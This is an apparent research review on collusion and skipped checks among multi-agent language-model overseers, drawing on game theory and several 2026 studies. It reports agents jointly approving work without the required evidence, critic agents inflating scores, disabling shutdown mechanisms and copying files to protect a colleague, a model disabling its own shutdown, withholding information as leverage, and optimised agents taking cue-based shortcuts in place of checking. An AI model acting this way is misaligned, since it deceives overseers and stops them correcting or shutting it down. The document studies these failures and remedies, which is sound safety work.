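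In the top two rows, the company has to accept both kinds of cooperation or do without either, whatever the rate of regrouping. With these frequencies, regrouping can keep one kind without the other only if an agent gains more than 0.6 by telling the truth. This threshold rises as opportunities for a cover-up become more frequent, because more of the value of staying on good terms then comes from cover-ups.

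Bonuses for teamwork can make cover-ups easier to sustain. If the company raises what each agent gains from joint checking from 2 to 4, the threshold for cover-ups in the last row falls from 0.67 to 0.55, because an agent that tells the truth now has more to lose. A reward for whistleblowers raises only the temptation to break a cover-up. It is also cheaper, since the company pays nothing as long as the reward deters collusion.

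Another option is to give different tasks to different groups. In Bendor and colleagues' example, a police chief keeps emergency officers together but often reshuffles traffic officers, who have more chances to take bribes. Similarly, a company could have a stable group check changes and a constantly changing group investigate faults. This works if checking alone gives the stable group enough reason to cooperate. If it doesn't, the best arrangement may be to give some teams just enough opportunities for harmful cooperation to keep their members cooperating. In one of the paper's examples, such teams spend two-thirds of their time on tasks where they could collude. This is worthwhile only if the benefit from an act of good cooperation is more than three times the harm from an act of bad cooperation.

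All of this assumes that regrouped workers never meet again, pass on no information and treat each new team as a fresh start. An agent that keeps its memory might not behave this way.

### Agents that stopped asking for evidence

Xinrui Shi, Yanzhe Zhang and Diyi Yang looked for collusion among language-model agents in *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (2026). Two agents work together for ten episodes. In each episode, both agents complete their own tasks, such as testing code or searching data, then exchange messages and accept or reject each other's work. An agent may accept the other's work only after receiving its complete work log. But the agents can send at most 1,000 characters per episode, and the logs average 5,289, so the rule requires them to reject.

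The bonus creates the opposite incentive. Both agents get 10 points for each of the two verdicts that correctly judges whether the work was right. In Luo and colleagues' runs of the same game, the work is right 87% of the time, so a pair that always accepts can expect 17.4 points per episode and a pair that always rejects can expect 2.6. After every episode, the agents see their points and write a private note on what to learn from the result, and they remember everything.

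According to the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, both agents accepted without the log at least once in 94% of the sequences, across ten models. This became the norm in 79% of sequences and happened in 66% of all episodes, though never in the first. Rates differed widely between models. On the ten task sequences that Luo and colleagues re-scored, Google's small open model Gemma 4 31B broke the rule jointly in 14% of episodes, Claude Opus 4.6 in 82% and Gemini 3.7 Flash in 85%.

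The pairs reached that outcome in different ways. Gemini 3.7 Flash agents usually negotiated openly and agreed that both should accept, since the full log would not fit. With GPT-5.6 Luna, one agent more often took the risk alone, and the other relaxed its standards after seeing the bonus. Claude Opus 4.6 agents usually came to the same conclusion without discussing it.

The agents were not breaking the rule simply to earn points. When the researchers rewarded acceptance whether or not the work was correct, joint rule-breaking by Gemini 3.7 Flash fell from 72% to zero. Rzeczpospolita takes this to mean that the model broke the rule only when it could justify it by the higher goal of judging the work correctly.

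### Whether approving correct work is collusion

These agents would be easy to defend. An agent that followed the rule could not approve anything, and because most of the work was right, it learned from accurate feedback in almost nine episodes out of ten that it had rejected good work. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) calls accepting a summary a reasonable adaptation to a rule that cannot be followed.

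But the instructions told the agents to maximise reward while complying with the rule, so the bonus did not excuse them from it. The verdicts also stopped working as checks. In Luo and colleagues' own run of one model, Qwen3.6-27B, the percentages imply that 21 of 26 faulty pieces of work were accepted, as were 124 of 174 correct ones. The sample is small, but there is no sign that faulty work was less likely to pass. A principal who saw only these approvals would learn nothing from them about whether a given piece of work was faulty, even though most of the approved work was correct.

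The agents' high accuracy is what makes the rule hard to keep. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, with an extra penalty for accepting faulty work. An agent without the log then does better to reject only if the extra penalty exceeds

(4*p* − 2)/(1 − *p*),

where *p* is the probability that the work is right. The penalty must be about 11 points when *p* is 87%, 36 when it is 95% and 196 when it is 99%. As agents improve, the same penalty does less to keep their reviewers honest.

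Loyalty may explain little of this behaviour. Both agents received the same bonus, so neither had to do the other a favour or fear retaliation. To test what kept the behaviour going, Cahyono used a simpler version of the game with only code tasks and two rounds of messages. Once both agents in a pair had accepted without the log for the second time, Cahyono saved their history and resumed it under different conditions. The table shows how often both agents accepted without the log afterwards.

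| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Bonus stops, and agents know it | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| 10-point penalty, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| 10-point penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Fresh agent replaces one, bonus stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Fresh agent replaces one, bonus continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
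| Fresh agents replace both, bonus continues | 12% | 79% | 16% |

Once the bonus had stopped, the pair never accepted together, because the newcomer always rejected. This is less reassuring than it looks, since the agent that stayed still accepted without the log in 73%, 99% and 56% of its verdicts, depending on the model. Cahyono also told GPT-6-Luna that its partner was new and had no memory of their earlier episodes. GPT-6-Luna accepted just as often as before, and it didn't mention the change in any of the 146 reasons it gave.

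These agents appear to have learned that a summary is good enough, and they applied this to every partner. In Bendor and colleagues' teams, by contrast, cooperation depends on a shared past and future. When Cahyono lifted the message limit and planted faulty work, the same agents read the logs and accepted only 2 of 135 faulty pieces. Agents trying to protect their partners would presumably have accepted more.

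All the histories came from pairs that had already broken the rule twice within ten episodes, so the rates may overstate how persistent the behaviour is in general.

### Protecting a colleague from shutdown

An agent that knows its colleague has failed and shields it anyway would be stronger evidence of loyalty. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) reports such behaviour in all eight models tested. In six scenarios, a critic agent evaluates another AI agent or manages the files that contain it, and doing the job faithfully leads to that agent's shutdown. A file or the critic's own memory describes its past relationship with the other agent as good, mixed or bad, with trust scores of 9.5, 5.2 and 2.1 out of 10.

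Nobody asked the critics to protect other agents, but they inflated scores, disabled the shutdown mechanism, copied the other agent's files to safety, or followed instructions only when they believed someone was watching. All of the models did some of this even for agents with a bad record, but they did it more for trusted ones. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a trusted agent in 99.7% of trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to object openly instead, refusing the task, calling the shutdown unethical and arguing that the other agent deserved an appeal.

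Knowing of a colleague also affected how the models treated their own shutdown. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials when it knew of a colleague and in 1% when it did not.

Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that the team does not know why the models do this. They may be playing the role of a loyal coworker, repeating patterns from their training data, overgeneralizing a lesson about avoiding harm, or acting on a genuine motive to preserve others. Google DeepMind had found that earlier attempts by models to save themselves came largely from prompts that stressed the importance of the models' goal. Song said her team's prompts contained no such language.

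*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication, replaced the AI colleague with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score, and kept the work history the same. The four models tested protected the human about as much as the AI. This counts against a special loyalty among AI systems and fits the idea that models apply harm avoidance too broadly. But a simple aversion to harm would not explain why a good working relationship makes models more protective. The paper suggests that models may attribute too much moral standing to other agents, whether human or AI.

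Role-play is harder to rule out, because the scenarios are fictional and make the relationship prominent. Inattention is a poor explanation, at least for Kimi K2.5. In 99% of its misaligned runs, its reasoning included an acknowledgement of the conflict with its instructions and a reason for going ahead. More reasoning increased the behaviour in Gemini 3 Flash but reduced it in Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2.

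The exact rates are uncertain. The replication confirmed the direction of the effect in most scenarios, but its figures for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original ones by more than 20 percentage points. The original team also got different results when it ran that model again.

Whatever its cause, this behaviour complicates the case for giving overseers concern for others. In the public goods game, an agent had to give its colleagues' payoffs a weight λ of at least 1/6 before it would do its check unprompted. Suppose an honest report on a colleague's poor work earns the overseer 1 unit and reduces the colleague's payoff by 5, because the colleague's team replaces it. The other benefits go to customers outside the group. The overseer will report honestly only if 1 ≥ 5λ, or λ ≤ 1/5, so only a weight between 1/6 and 1/5 produces both careful checks and honest reports. Developers could widen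 this narrow range by having the agent care about the customers too.

### Measuring collusion by what the group loses

An auditor needs a baseline to judge whether cooperation has turned into collusion. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks with a known best answer, such as scheduling meetings, assigning software work or transferring patients between hospitals. Each agent controls some of the choices, and a formula scores the combined choices for the whole group. The group's regret is the best possible score minus the score it reached, so if the best score is 20 and the agents reach 17, their regret is 3.

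To see who benefited, the researchers calculate how much more each agent could have earned by changing only its own choice. A coalition's advantage is the outsiders' average for this figure minus the members' average. If the outsiders each missed out on 0.5 and the members on 0.1, the coalition's advantage is 0.4. A language model also reads the messages and scores them from 0 to 5 for signs of collusion.

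The main experiment gave two agents with ordinary instructions a private channel, in groups built from each of 19 models. The pair's advantage rose in 11 of the 19, but the message score rose by a point or more in only two. When the researchers told the pair to maximise its own joint reward, the advantage rose in 15 models and the message score rose by a point or more in 15. The rise in advantage under ordinary instructions is weak evidence that a private channel alone causes collusion, because about half the models would show a rise by chance if the channel had no effect. The researchers also could not separate the effect of secrecy from that of having an extra channel to coordinate on.

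Nakamura and colleagues describe "collusion on paper", in which agents plan to collude in their messages but often choose actions that do not serve the plan. They may coordinate badly, or have no action available that would help them. In the hospital task, coalitions that included the agent in charge of shared resources reliably achieved their aims, while coalitions of ordinary departments often failed. An auditor who read only the messages could therefore accuse agents that did no harm and miss a pair that gained an advantage but whose messages seemed innocent.

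Regret also depends on the objective the auditor chooses. In Shi, Zhang and Yang's game, a pair that always accepts has less regret than an obedient pair if the objective is the bonus. It appears to collude only if the objective includes the evidence rule. Many real oversight tasks also have no known best answer to compare with. Two of the remedies that Nakamura and colleagues tested significantly reduced collusion without requiring a known best answer. One was auditing the private channel, and the other was checking agents' claims instead of trusting them.

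### Separate families, rotation and independent rewards

One response is to choose overseers from different model families, which may also make them less likely to share the same blind spots. In Cahyono's experiments, this did not prevent collusion while the bonus continued. When a fresh agent from another family replaced one member of a colluding pair, both agents were again accepting without the log within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs. The rate depended on the newcomer. Joint acceptance returned in 12 of 15 runs when a DeepSeek agent joined a GPT-6-Luna agent, but in only 6 of 15 when a Gemini agent did. A company would do better to test how readily a model gives up the rule than to rely on the model coming from a different maker.

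Rotation has a similar weakness, because agents can carry the habit of joint acceptance with them. With the bonus still running, GPT-6-Luna and Gemini pairs relapsed faster when one experienced agent stayed than when both were new. Wiping both agents' memories brings rotation closer to the fresh start that Bendor and colleagues assume. Once the bonus had stopped, a full wipe ended joint acceptance, but removing only the chat, the private notes or the reasons for past verdicts usually did not. If the bonus remains, fresh agents can learn joint acceptance again, as DeepSeek pairs did in every run. When there was no bonus, working with an honest newcomer lowered the experienced agent's acceptance rate from 88% to 73% for GPT-6-Luna and from 100% to 56% for Gemini.

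Rewarding each overseer separately would not be enough either. In Shi, Zhang and Yang's game, an agent rewarded only for the accuracy of its own verdict would still expect 8.7 points for accepting and 1.3 for rejecting. The reward has to be independent of both the partner and the outcome. Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B with such a reward. When the agent has the complete log, it earns 1 point for a correct verdict and loses 1 for a wrong one. Without the log, it loses 1 point for accepting and earns nothing for rejecting, however good the work was. A separate reward for the agent's own task kept it from neglecting that task.

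After 192 training games, joint acceptance without the log fell from 65% of episodes to 1%, though the agents still saw the same misleading feedback during play. When the log could fit and did arrive, they accepted 92% of the time, as before, so they had not simply learned to reject. When a trained agent was paired with an untrained one, the trained agent accepted without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, while its partner still did so in 69%. One trained reviewer can therefore block most joint approvals without correcting its partner's behavior.

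The method needs a check, outside the agents' control, that the evidence has arrived. This is easy when the evidence is a log or a set of passed tests, but harder when an overseer has to judge whether a colleague's explanation is honest. The training also covered only one game, so it may not carry over to other rules.

The simplest and most effective change in Cahyono's experiments was making the rule possible to follow. Before a company penalises its overseers for approving changes without the full record, it should make sure they can obtain and read that record in the time and tokens they have.

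Breaking up overseers' relationships also weakens the threat to stop checking, so a company that regroups its agents often and wipes their memories will have to rely more on fines.

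## Whether current models give up oversight when it costs them

The pessimistic case assumes that an agent will skip a check whenever skipping leaves it slightly better off. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) built a game based on Holmstrom's theory of teams to test this assumption on language models.

### A hazard that only the other agent can look up

In the Dialogue Moral Hazard Game, two agents each own a case with several options. The options have visible values, but one option in each case is secretly unsafe. Each agent can look up the unsafe option only in its partner's case.

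Each agent first chooses between working and querying. If it works, it answers an easy question about its own case and earns 0.35. If it queries, it gives up the 0.35, loses a further *k* and learns which of its partner's options is unsafe. It can then post a warning on a board that both agents read. Finally, each agent picks an option in its own case. An agent earns 0.15 for picking the most valuable safe option, and the team earns a bonus of 1 if both agents pick correctly.

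A query resembles reading another team's change before it goes live, because it takes the agent away from its own work and benefits the other team first. The game records separately whether an agent looked, whether it passed on what it found, and whether its partner used the warning.

### When a query becomes a private loss

To isolate the incentive, Malenfant first replaced the partner with a script that always queries, always posts an accurate warning and always acts on the warnings it gets. The tested agent can then get its own case right whatever it does, but the team earns the bonus only if the agent queries. Let α be the agent's share of the bonus. Querying gives it

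0.15 + α − *k*,

and working gives it 0.15 + 0.35 = 0.50. The two are equal when

α* = 0.35 + *k*.

Above this boundary a self-interested agent queries, and below it the agent works.

With two equal shares, α is 0.5. If a query carries a penalty of 0.20, the agent benefits from querying only when α is above 0.55, so its share is too small. It gets 0.45 by querying and 0.50 by working, so querying leaves it 0.05 worse off. Its partner gains 0.65 from the query, with 0.50 from its half of the bonus and 0.15 for getting its own case right.

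Malenfant varied the cost from 0 to 0.40 and the share from 0 to 1, and collected 3,015 decisions from each of five models. In the prompt, Malenfant showed the agent the payoffs and told it to maximise its own payoff. The table gives the percentage of decisions in which each model queried.

| Model | All private losses | Loss of 0.05 | Break-even | Gain of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0% | 0.0% | 68.9% | 100.0% |
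| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.3% | 14.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 70.2% | 66.9% | 79.3% | 99.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 97.9% | 99.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

OpenAI's Sol and Nvidia's Nemotron did almost exactly what the theory predicts. The share at which they switched to querying differed from α* by an average of 0.013 for Sol and 0.024 for Nemotron. Anthropic's Opus also switched close to the boundary, with an average error of 0.030. Further from the boundary, it queried in 15% of decisions when querying meant a loss of 0.05 and in 59% when the loss was larger, although a larger loss should have made it query less often.

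Fable queried almost regardless of the payoffs. Even when it received no share of the bonus, it queried in about 95% of decisions. At the highest cost, querying without a share loses the agent 0.75 and gains its partner 1.15. If concern for the partner explains this, Fable gave the partner's payoff a weight λ of at least 0.65. Huang, Tharas and colleagues estimated λ for five models, and four of them had a value of 0.11 or less.

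Poor arithmetic does not explain the differences, since every model identified the choice with the higher payoff at least 99.7% of the time when asked separately. In the one-line reasons that the prompt requested, Fable typically acknowledged that working had the higher payoff, but refused to let the partner's case go wrong for a small gain. These reasons may be rationalisations. The prompt also asked for a "safety-or-format check" in each reason, which may have nudged the models towards safety. All five models received this request, so it cannot explain why Sol and Fable differed so much.

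Sol and Nemotron were also following their instructions. A team that tells its agent to look after its own payoff should expect the agent to skip unprofitable checks, and a company could restore those checks by adjusting the payoffs. Fable protected the other team by overriding its instructions. That is welcome in an overseer, but Fable's principal might like it less in other settings.

### The same models without a script

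In the full game, the partner is a copy of the same model, the two split the bonus equally, and neither knows whether the other will query. If both query, each gets 0.65 − *k*, where *k* is the cost of a query. If neither does, each gets 0.35. An agent that works while its partner queries gets 0.50, and one that queries alone gets −*k*. The game is therefore a stag hunt when *k* is below 0.15 and a prisoner's dilemma when *k* is between 0.15 and 0.30. Above 0.30, both agents are better off if neither queries.

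The next table shows how often each model queried, based on 45 episodes at each cost.

| Query cost | Sol | Opus 4.8 | Muse | Nemotron | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 77% | 49% | 56% |
| 0.10 | 99% | 90% | 48% | 39% | 27% |
| 0.15 | 99% | 87% | 52% | 36% | 6% |
| 0.20 | 78% | 53% | 53% | 31% | 1% |
| 0.30 | 70% | 46% | 8% | 20% | 1% |
| 0.40 | 4% | 13% | 3% | 24% | 0% |

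Sol and Fable rank in the opposite order from the scripted test. Sol never accepted a private loss in that test, but here it queried in 78% of cases at a cost of 0.20, where querying loses 0.05 if the partner also queries and more if the partner does not. Perhaps Sol expected its partner, a copy of itself, to make the same choice. The options would then be both agents querying or neither querying, and querying is better up to a cost of 0.30.

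Malenfant does not establish why Fable stopped so early, but the difference between the two set-ups may explain it. In the scripted test, Fable knew that a query would prevent an unsafe choice and that working would lead to one. In the full game, a query helps only if the warning gets through and the partner acts on it, and the bonus also requires the partner to query. When querying has no cost, a self-interested agent should query only if it thinks its partner will query with probability above 0.70. This threshold rises to 0.90 at a cost of 0.10, and at 0.15 the agent would have to be certain. Fable had almost stopped querying by the time the cost reached 0.15.

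Fable also queried more often when the bonus was larger. With the query cost held at 0.10, it never queried without a bonus, and it queried in 68% of cases when the bonus was 1.6 times its usual size. It seems to have weighed the query cost against the benefit when the benefit was uncertain, but ignored the cost when harm was certain. Reviewing changes is more like the full game, because an overseer does not know in advance whether a change contains a fault. Fable's 97.9% is therefore a poor guide to how many changes it would read.

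Some of the decline in the table comes from formatting failures rather than from less willingness. As the cost rose from 0 to 0.40, the share of Muse agents whose replies all followed the required format fell from 72% to 3%. Muse never earned the 0.35 at any cost level, so it did not switch to its own work either. Fable broke the format about half the time, and its teams never earned the bonus, even when queries were free.

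Smaller models failed in other ways. Malenfant tested 13 smaller open models, and 11 of them succeeded as a team less than 2% of the time, compared with about 12% for agents that chose at random. Qwen3-0.6B hardly ever queried. Gemma-2-2B queried in 78% of cases, but a correct warning led to a correct choice only 9% of the time. Mistral NeMo rarely produced a valid reply. A company that saw only the failures could have accused all three models of shirking.

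### Larger groups

Malenfant also arranged up to ten agents in a ring, where each could query only the next agent's hazard. At a cost of 0.10, Opus's query rate fell from 90% with two agents to 15% with ten. Sol's fell only from 100% to 96%, and Nemotron's showed no clear trend.

The more likely obstacle is trust, since the volunteer's dilemma doesn't apply when no other agent in the ring could make the same query. The bonus is paid only if every agent gets its case right, so an agent should query only if it thinks there is at least a 90% chance that all the others will. A single partner must therefore be 90% reliable, while nine partners must each be about 98.8% reliable. Opus's decline fits this reasoning, though its own reliability fell much further than the reliability required of each partner rose.

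Even Sol's teams did worse as they grew. Teams of ten earned the bonus 69% of the time, close to the 66% expected if each agent is right 96% of the time and their mistakes are independent. Large groups therefore need overseers that almost never miss a check when every check matters.

### High scores from agents that stopped looking

Models can also learn to skip checks. Malenfant let models improve their own instructions with GEPA, a method in which a model reads records of its past games and their scores, proposes new instructions and keeps those that score best. Muse's team success rose from 22% to 100%, while its query rate fell from 51% to 0.3%.

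In three separate runs, Muse arrived at the same shortcut, which was to avoid the option with the highest visible value and take the next one. This works because the unsafe option in the standard game always has the highest visible value. The agents aren't told this, but it can be learned from the scores over many games. An agent that uses the shortcut can also keep the 0.35 for its own work. Two such agents score 1.00 each, against 0.55 for two agents that query and do everything else correctly, so the shortcut was the better choice by the optimiser's measure.

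Malenfant then kept the optimised instructions fixed and changed the cue. Muse's success fell to 12.5% when the unsafe option no longer depended on visible value, and to zero when the lowest-valued option was always the unsafe one. With its original instructions, Muse succeeded in 89% and 100% of those games, respectively. Opus scored 100% in the standard game with each of its three optimised sets of instructions. With one set, it queried every time and still scored 100% after both changes. With the other two, it hardly ever queried and failed just as Muse did.

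An overseer can save a lot of effort by learning which changes usually cause trouble, which is fine while the pattern holds. But a company that rewards its overseers only for avoiding outages cannot tell which of them still read the changes until a new kind of fault appears.

Malenfant's remedy, called CREDIT, trains agents on sets of games that look identical but hide different unsafe options, so no visible cue works in all of them. It credits a query only for how much it improves on the best result the agents could have reached without querying. After this training, Muse and Opus always queried and always succeeded, with the original cue and with both changes. A company could do something similar by planting faults that break the usual pattern. However, every case in the game contains a hazard, so the training did not test whether agents would keep checking when most checks find nothing.

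With its original instructions, Opus queried in 90% of cases in the standard game but almost never after the cue changed, while Muse's rate rose from about half to 86%. The new cue cannot explain either shift, because an agent cannot see which option is unsafe before it decides whether to query. Something else about the runs must have affected the models' choices, so readers should be cautious about all the query rates.

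### When helping is free

Models can fall short even when they lose nothing by cooperating. In the experiment by Yadav and colleagues, where sending information carried no penalty, o3 reached 17% of the best possible output, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 79% and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 65%.

The agents' private notes suggest that o3 withheld information deliberately. Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 notes for explicit mentions of withholding, leverage or putting one's own tasks first. They found them in 39% of o3's notes and in none of the notes by Gemini 2.5 Pro or Sonnet 4. In one note, o3 called a piece of data "a great bargaining chip", even though it would have kept its own copy of anything it sent.

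Such language is not a reliable test, though, because it appeared in only 0.1% of o3-mini's notes, and o3-mini did almost as badly as o3 when software made all the requests. In that condition, the agents still had to hand in their own finished work. o3 answered 62% of requests and handed in only 43% of the tasks for which it held every piece. When software answered the requests instead, o3 handed in all such tasks. Some of what looks like unwillingness may therefore come from agents losing track of their own work when they also have requests to handle. An overseer with its own task and a queue of changes to read is in a similar position.

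Competition may also be part of the explanation. In one variant, the agents could not see one another's earnings. Output rose by 49% for GPT-5-mini and more than doubled from a very low start for GPT-4.1-mini, but fell by 15% for Sonnet 4. This variant also removed public system messages and the agents' own earlier notes, so the effect of hiding earnings alone is unclear.

Other tests from 2026 examine whether agents withhold information when they have some reason to keep a secret. In *EnactToM* (2026), agents share tasks that involve moving between rooms and handling objects, and some also have private goals. In 7 of 40 cases, an agent had a fact that its partner needed but shared it only after the partner had acted on a wrong guess. The timing alone does not show that the delay was strategic. Private goals did not always lower performance, since Kimi-K2.5 did better on the hard mixed-motive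 tasks than on the hard cooperative ones. Some agents revealed their private goals so early that their partners could block them.

*M3-BENCH* (2026) includes a task closer to incident reporting. One of five agents sees which of three situations the group is in and can share or withhold this information before the group acts. The benchmark records withholding, signs of lying, and attempts to regain credibility, which should make it easier to tell a deceptive informant from a careless one.

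### How wording changes the choice

Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) built the largest set of games, *GT-HarmBench*. They had a language model turn a catalogue of AI risks into 1,535 stories in which two parties must each choose between two actions. In one story, a defence minister must decide whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons while a rival makes the same decision. Claude Opus 4.5 recommended accepting the limits, and Grok 4.1 Fast recommended rapid deployment.

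Each of 15 models advised both parties. They reached the best total result in 61% of the stories. In the prisoner's dilemmas, both parties cooperated in 47% of cases on average, but the rate was 98% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast.

Incentives alone don't explain these results well. Cooperation should be easier in a stag hunt, where nobody gains by abandoning a partner that cooperates. Gemini 3 Flash fits that prediction, cooperating in 18% of prisoner's dilemmas and 85% of stag hunts. But GPT-5.2 cooperated in 59% of prisoner's dilemmas and only 31% of stag hunts, and Claude Opus 4.5 also cooperated less in stag hunts. These models may defect more to protect themselves in case a partner defects than to take advantage of a partner that cooperates. If so, assuring them that their partners will cooperate would help more than fining them for defecting.

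Cobben and colleagues then added numerical payoffs to the stories. Across the games of chicken (where the worst outcome is for neither side to back down) and the prisoner's dilemmas, the share of best results fell by 10.6 percentage points on average. It fell by 15 to 30 points for the GPT-5 models and a few others, but hardly changed for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o. When the researchers kept the payoffs but removed the stories, the models defected in 91% of prisoner's dilemmas.

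Experiments that present bare payoffs, as CoopEval does, probably overstate how often the same models would defect in a realistic setting. Malenfant's scripted test also displayed the payoffs, which makes Fable's willingness to query at a loss more surprising and Sol's refusal less so. The stories in *GT-HarmBench* may understate defection, because they spell out what is at stake, whereas a request to review a routine change mentions neither payoffs nor disaster.

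### How much stylised games can say about deployed agents

Most of this evidence is open to doubt. The private cost in these games is a number in a prompt, and a model loses nothing when it gives up 0.35. A deployed overseer that ran a check would have less time and fewer tokens for its own task, and it would not be told what the check was worth. It would also work with the same agents again. In *GT-HarmBench*, the models only recommended what someone else should do.

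Cobben and colleagues acknowledge that their games leave out repetition, private information and larger groups. They argue that failure in these simple games is informative because the conflict between individual and collective interest is so plain. This is a good argument about competence, since an agent that cannot solve a simple problem will probably struggle with a harder one. It is a weaker argument about willingness, because an agent may act differently when the conflict is plain, as their experiment with numerical payoffs suggests.

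The bias could also go either way. An agent might give up points freely in a game but skimp on reading changes when its token budget is nearly gone. Or it might read every change because it was instructed to, without considering how many tokens that uses. The games do not show which is more likely.

The results do rule out some general claims. Under the same instructions and payoffs, some models never queried at a loss to themselves and another almost always did, so we can't say of current models in general that they will shirk or that they will do as they are told. A company also can't rely on how a model behaved in one test, since Sol and Fable traded places when the script was removed. The rates are weak evidence of how often a deployed agent will check.

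### A test on real work

A more direct test would give agents ordinary tasks on a shared platform and a standing duty to review one another's changes, without mentioning payoffs. The experimenter would randomly assign agents to conditions. In one condition, the tokens for reviews would come from a separate allowance. In the others, they would come from the agent's own budget, which would range from ample to barely enough for its task. To measure how carefully the agents read, the experimenter would plant faults that were rare and varied enough that no shortcut could find them.

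The test would mainly measure how quickly checking declines as reviews use more of an agent's own budget. The condition with a separate allowance would show how much an agent misses for other reasons. The results for Malenfant's weaker models and for o3 in Yadav and colleagues' study show that this comparison is necessary. If an agent finds 90% of the planted faults when reviews have a separate allowance and 40% when they use up its own budget, the drain on its budget is the problem, and the company should fund reviews separately. If it finds 40% in both conditions, separate funding will not help. About 200 planted faults in each condition would usually be enough to detect a fall from 90% to 80%, provided the agents' mistakes were independent. Copies of one model may well miss the same faults, so the test would need more faults, spread across many kinds of change.

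## Whether repetition, sanctions and contracts work on current models

Under repetition, reputation, mediation or contracts, five self-interested agents could all do their checks in equilibrium, or all skip them, and the theory does not predict which. Tewolde and colleagues built CoopEval (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) to see how often language models reach the better outcome.

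### Six models under four mechanisms

The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with step-by-step reasoning and one without. The prompts told each model to maximise its own points and gave the moves neutral labels, so that no model could recognise a game by its name. In most settings every combination of models played three times, and the models made more than 50,000 decisions in total.

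The main results cover four games: the prisoner's dilemma, the traveler's dilemma, the trust game and a public goods game. In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5, and the one with the lower price gains 2 at the other's expense. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with another, which decides whether to share the returns. The public goods game, which has three players, is the closest to shared oversight. Each player can keep 1 unit or contribute it. Contributions grow by half and the players share the result equally, so a contributor gets back only 0.5 of its own unit.

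Under repetition, the same agents had an 80% chance of playing together again after each round, and they saw what everyone had done in the last three rounds. Under reputation, partners changed every round. One version showed each partner's recent rounds, and a fuller version also showed what that partner's earlier partners had done. For mediation and contracts, each agent proposed a design, the group voted, and the agents then decided whether to use the winning one.

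The table scales the results so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which the more successful models become more common.

| Mechanism | Four games | Public goods game only | Four games, after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.03 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.33 | 0.992 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.321 | 0.17 | – |
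| Reputation, fuller record | 0.227 | 0.10 | – |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 0.47 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.88 | 0.999 |

Without a mechanism, the recent models defected almost every time, whether or not they reasoned first. With one, they differed widely in how much of the available gain they captured, even though the theorem behind CoopEval promises a fully cooperative equilibrium under all four mechanisms. (The promise is slightly weaker for the versions of repetition and reputation that the models actually played. With only three rounds of history, the proof yields an ordinary Nash equilibrium, which may rest on threats that the players would not want to carry out.)

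Repetition did poorly in the public goods game, even though the threat to stop contributing should have been strong enough. A player that keeps its unit gains 0.5 once and then loses 0.5 in every later round, so a 50% chance of another round should be enough to deter it. The chance was 80%, so the models may not weigh the future as the formula assumes. In the prisoner's dilemma, raising the chance of another round from 70% to 90% made little difference under repetition. Under the simpler form of reputation, it lowered the score from 0.54 to 0.32, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Keeping a company's overseers together for longer may therefore not make them check more.

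Mediation also worked less well in the public goods game. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate, and a single player that doesn't delegate can stop the mediator from cooperating on behalf of the rest.

Contracts worked best because a group needs only one good proposal. In the public goods game, 94% of the contracts that models proposed would have made contributing at least as good as keeping the unit, whatever the others did. The total score was high, but there were large transfers between players. Claude averaged 0.85 points under contracts in this game, less than the 1 point it would have received if nobody had contributed, while Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 it would have received under full cooperation. Both figures varied a lot between repeats. Even so, a contract could get all of a company's changes read and still leave one team worse off than with no oversight.

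### What happens when successful models spread

The averages above give each model an equal share of the population. In practice, teams might replace an agent that earns little. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this with replicator dynamics, a method from evolutionary game theory. At each of 1,000 steps, a model's share grows if it earns more than the others against the current population.

Without a mechanism, the defectors drove out GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated, and the average fell to 0.021. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the average rose to nearly 1. Under these mechanisms, agents that cooperated with one another earned more than agents that didn't, so selfish agents no longer had the advantage.

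The simulation changed only the shares of six models, none of which learned, based on a few games per combination, so it could not produce a new agent designed to exploit the others. Five teams that each choose their own agent also look more like the mixed population at the start than the selected one at the end. Repetition scored 0.33 in the starting population, so the company might have to wait for better results until its teams replaced their weaker agents, and the teams would need to know which agents those were.

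### Why reputation did so badly

In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that some mechanisms were easier for the models to understand than others. A contract states how the payoffs change, and with a mediator the agent only has to decide whether to delegate. With a reputation record, the agent has to work out what a history means, what the partner will do next and how to respond. More information seems to have made this harder, since the fuller record worked less well than the simple one.

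The models' reasoning fits this account. Under reputation, they mentioned uncertainty about the other players in 58% of cases, far more often than under any other mechanism. They also cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the last round than with partners that had no history, so a good record brought little reward. In the public goods game, every model except the two Gemini models free-rode at least half the time in the first round, so later partners had bad records to react to.

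Tewolde warns against judging whole families of mechanisms by these scores, because CoopEval tested only one or two versions of each. Contracts and mediation may have succeeded partly because a vote selected a single proposal. Reputation might have done better if the agents had first agreed on what counts as a good record.

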